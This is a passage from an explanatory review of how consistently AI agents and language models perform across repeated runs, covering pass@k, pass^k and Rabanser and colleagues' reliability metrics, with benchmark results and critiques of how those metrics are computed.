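A user who asks once would do better with the model that writes less, but one who takes a vote over several answers would do better with the model that writes more. In the squared-error version, the model that writes more has a lower average bias term (0.16 versus 0.36) but higher error-incoherence (0.77 versus 0.40).

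The real results followed this pattern at long output lengths. Mode accuracy kept rising after the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving, and mode leakage rose with it. This supports the finding by Hägele and colleagues that long reasoning goes with more scatter, here using lengths that the researchers had changed through training. However, the comparison is between differently trained models, not between longer and shorter runs of the same model. Mode leakage also counts every answer that differs from the most common one, including right answers when the most common one is wrong.

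In three of the four combinations of model and test that Nohara and colleagues present in detail, mode leakage was high for the shortest outputs, fell at intermediate lengths and then rose again. The models had often not settled on any answer when outputs were short. With long outputs, the most common answer was more often right, but more of the runs departed from it.

This U-shaped curve may help reconcile the results with *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, which reported that models repeat their mistakes more consistently when they reason before answering. Some reasoning could lead most runs to the same answer, right or wrong, while very long reasoning gives individual runs more chances to end up at a different one. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly. A direct test would measure repeated and scattered errors separately in one model, on the same questions, with reasoning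 ranging from none to very long.

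## Whether an agent does the same thing on every run

An agent is a system in which a language model acts through tools, such as a database or a web browser, over many steps. Each tool's reply affects what the model does next, so a small early difference can lead two runs of the same task to diverge. The outcome, the sequence of steps and the number of tool calls can each vary. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on the same order in five separate runs. The agent might grant it three times and refuse it twice. It might read the refund policy before looking up the order in some runs and after in others. One run might make three database queries and another forty.

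### One success or success every time

Two measures with similar names describe how outcomes vary. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent run, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 33%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. If a company's agent issues refunds without a human check, pass^5 is the more useful measure, because a customer who gets the wrong result doesn't benefit from four other runs that would have gone well.

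Pass@k and pass^k are easy to mix up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) mislabels GPT-4o's pass^8 of 25% on one benchmark as pass@8. The figure can't be pass@8 because the paper gives a pass@1 of 61% on the same benchmark, and extra attempts can't lower the chance of at least one success.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pass^k measure. In this benchmark, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow a written policy while it reads and changes the company's database. Software then compares the final database with the only correct result and checks that the agent told the customer everything it should have. The conversation can therefore differ between runs without affecting the score.

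If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of five runs succeed, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. The benchmark score is the average of pass^k over tasks.

GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, which an average success rate doesn't show.

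### Current scores

A literature search found no pass^k results for the newest models on τ-bench, but later benchmarks use the measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs. It tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and an attempt failed if the agent left the database in the wrong state or made an extra change.

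The table shows seven of the models. The last column is the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs divided by the average success rate. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses this ratio to measure robustness.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks never solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 0.39 |
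| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 0.78 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 0.14 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average success but second by the number of tasks it solved every time. Compared with GPT-5.4, it solved 103 more tasks in all 20 runs and failed 102 more in all 20. A company that can check results and retry would do better with GPT-5.4 or Kimi K3, which solved 94% of the tasks at least once. If a company gets only one attempt, it would have to weigh GPT-5.4's higher average against Astra's more predictable successes.

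Most of the pass^20 scores that Li and colleagues publish are higher than these counts imply, because they calculate (c/n)^k for each task. For a task with 19 successes in 20 runs, this formula gives 0.36, whereas a strict count gives 0. Their score for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, matches 241/507, so they seem to have used the strict count for that model. They may therefore have used different formulas for the two scores behind the published gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra (46.89%).

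Some of the variation comes from sources other than the agents. The model that plays the customer phrases its replies differently from run to run, and a technical failure such as a server error counts as a failed attempt. If 1% of attempts failed for technical reasons, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks.

### Consistent outcomes, including consistent failure

pass^k rewards only success. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from ability, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and define twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

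Their formula for outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of success on a task. Two independent runs have the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the formula rescales this agreement so that a 50% chance of success scores 0 and certain success or certain failure scores 1. At p = 0.8, two runs agree 68% of the time and the score is 0.36. Four readers found a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint. The revised version corrects it, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

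The table compares this score with pass^5 and pass@5 for four imaginary agents that each attempt ten tasks five times.

| Agent | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves eight tasks, never the other two | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Solves every task in four of five runs | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0.36 |
| Solves every task in one of five runs | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0.36 |
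| Never solves any task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Outcome consistency separates the first two agents, which have the same accuracy, but it doesn't separate the first from the last, so readers also need accuracy or pass^k. The same problem occurs with real models. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents have to rebuild electronic circuits from experiments, tested GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max twice each, and each model's two trials differed little only because both scored close to zero.

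The score can also fall while an agent improves. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. (Error-incoherence on SWE-bench, which equals the pass rate of a unit test, would rise from 0 to 0.5 over the same change.)

Using only a few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With K runs per task, the expected score is

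(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

With five runs, an agent with p = 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with p = 0.8 scores 0.49 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues ran every model five times, so their scores are more reliable for comparing models than as absolute values.

### Different paths and different costs

Two further metrics compare the actions in each pair of runs. The first measures only how often the agent uses each type of action. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. The second also reflects the order of the actions. It is 1 minus the average number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, with each pair's count first divided by the length of its longer sequence.

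Suppose an agent looks up the order, reads the policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer in one run, and swaps the first two steps in another. Both runs use the same four actions once each, so the first metric is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four steps, so the second metric is 0.5. An auditor who has to confirm that the agent read the policy before every refund would care about the second metric. A fixed order may be no advantage in open-ended work, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving path consistency out of the total there.

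Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources, such as money, time or number of calls, varies between runs. It equals e to the power of minus the average, across resources, of the standard deviation divided by the mean. If four runs cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, the ratio is 1, and resource consistency is 0.37. The calculation uses only successful runs, so that an agent that gives up early doesn't appear to need fewer resources.

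Path metrics show that two runs differ but not where they diverged. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) looked for that point in a search agent that a company already uses, tracing 8,092 pairs of differing responses to the first step at which the two runs acted differently. The runs most often diverged during retrieval planning, when the agent decides what to search for. Only 18% of pairs had identical searches and differed just in the final text. The agent also kept searching in 89.8% of the runs in which it had already found the right page, which adds steps at which runs can diverge. Despite these differences, the final answers usually had the same meaning.

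### Rewording, faults and self-assessment

To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that imitate hurried users, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The metric is accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out, as they can in tests of single answers.

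Some rewordings also change the task. One of the published examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city the question is about.

They used the same ratio for tool failures and for harmless changes to the environment, such as renamed data fields. Most models scored close to 1 on both. The tool-failure test may have been too easy. It selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but according to the published pseudocode, the software retried each one up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, of the faults would persist, so the agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of its calls.

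Predictability measures how well an agent's confidence matches whether it succeeded or failed. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated its calibration, its AUROC and a Brier score, which they subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. Only the Brier score counts toward the overall reliability score, and it depends partly on accuracy. An agent that is right 50% of the time and always states 50% confidence gets 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% gets 0.91. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

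### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. An earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

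The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while this score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier with τ-bench's small set of tools than on the open web.

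The Brier score tends to rise with accuracy, so it can't explain why the gains were small. Outcome consistency might explain part of it, because a model that moves from steady failure to occasional success on hard tasks becomes less consistent. Some real progress could therefore look like stagnation. Reporting pass^5 for each model would help to distinguish real progress from stagnation.

Agents chose similar types of actions from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Costs varied most on GAIA. Many Claude and Gemini models took far more actions on harder questions, which made their costs less predictable.

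Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. Two features of the test might also produce this pattern. A small model that fails the hard tasks every time is scored as perfectly consistent on them. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which still leaves some variation, but reasoning models don't allow this setting and ran with their providers' defaults. Many of the larger models were reasoning models, so their sampling may have been more random.

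Reasoning models were more reliable overall than the others, though by less than their lead in accuracy would suggest. They were not clearly more consistent on τ-bench, and the difference in temperature might also help explain this.

Prompt robustness differed widely between models. Most of the leading ones lost little accuracy on reworded τ-bench tasks, while several dropped sharply on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, but a web agent can start with the wrong search and base every later step on it.

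Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in the Claude family, but models' ability to tell their successes from their failures did not improve steadily. On τ-bench this ability generally rose, but most models' confidence was still no better than chance for choosing which results to trust. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly better than chance. On GAIA the ability stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

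Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look overconfident. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, calibration improved more than any other measure, because agents no longer lost marks for being confident in right answers that the answer key counted as wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, which is what one might expect if agents had failed the faulty tasks on every run.

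These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software framework, and the τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks. If an agent goes from five successes to four on one of those tasks, its outcome consistency changes by about 0.025.

### Whether more capable agents become reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that capability will eventually provide it. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and they expect this to continue because evaluators keep writing harder tests as models improve. Meanwhile, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. An operator can identify the tasks that an agent consistently fails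 and send them to a person, but cannot do this if the failures change from run to run.

Later results with newer models support both sides, depending on how hard the tasks are. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop computer tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four of the five, and six in none. The formula above would give it an outcome consistency of 0.97. At this level of accuracy, there is little variation left to measure, which fits the objection, and an operator can plan for the six tasks that the model failed every time.

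The difference between accuracy and reliability is clear on harder tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, ran each task five times, and awarded partial credit for incomplete solutions.

| Model | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit in all five runs | Tasks with full credit at least once | Typical variation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
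| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9 | 47 | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15 | 36 | 7.3 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly better on an average run and much better for a user who can test several attempts, but GPT-6 Astra repeats its successes more often. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern on the business tasks, where it had fewer successes than GPT-5.4 but solved nearly twice as many tasks every time. Consistency can evidently improve without a matching gain in accuracy, which supports treating the two separately. The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found up to May 2026 may also not describe every later model. None of these newer tests applied the full set of metrics from Rabanser and colleagues, so it remains unknown whether the latest agents are also better at recognizing their own failures.

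GPT-6 Astra is more consistent on some tests than on others. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, it attempted each of 20 worlds three times, solving 11, 13 and 13 of them. The totals are close, but on eight worlds it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1 had mixed results on seven. Results vary most when the chance of success is near one half, so the newest agents may look inconsistent on tests at the limit of their ability and consistent on easier ones.

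An agent's overall score can stay stable while its scores on individual tasks change a lot between runs. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, varying by only 0.4 points between runs, but the largest variation within tasks, 16.9 points. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks, between 18% and 46% of them changed score, depending on the model. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average change was at most 0.03 for every model. For one Claude Sonnet model, close to a quarter of the variation in recorded scores depended on which run the evaluators happened to save.

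An agent can fail as consistently as it succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, found that 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one class of tasks and that the failures recurred across attempts. Retrying helps when an agent fails only on some runs, but an agent that makes the same wrong decision each time needs a different model, better instructions or a person to take over.

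Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting whether an agent succeeds on all of k runs, because average accuracy measures only capability. They also say that a reliability claim applies only to the exact system and conditions that the evaluators tested. If a company changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to repeat the affected tests, even if average accuracy stays the same.
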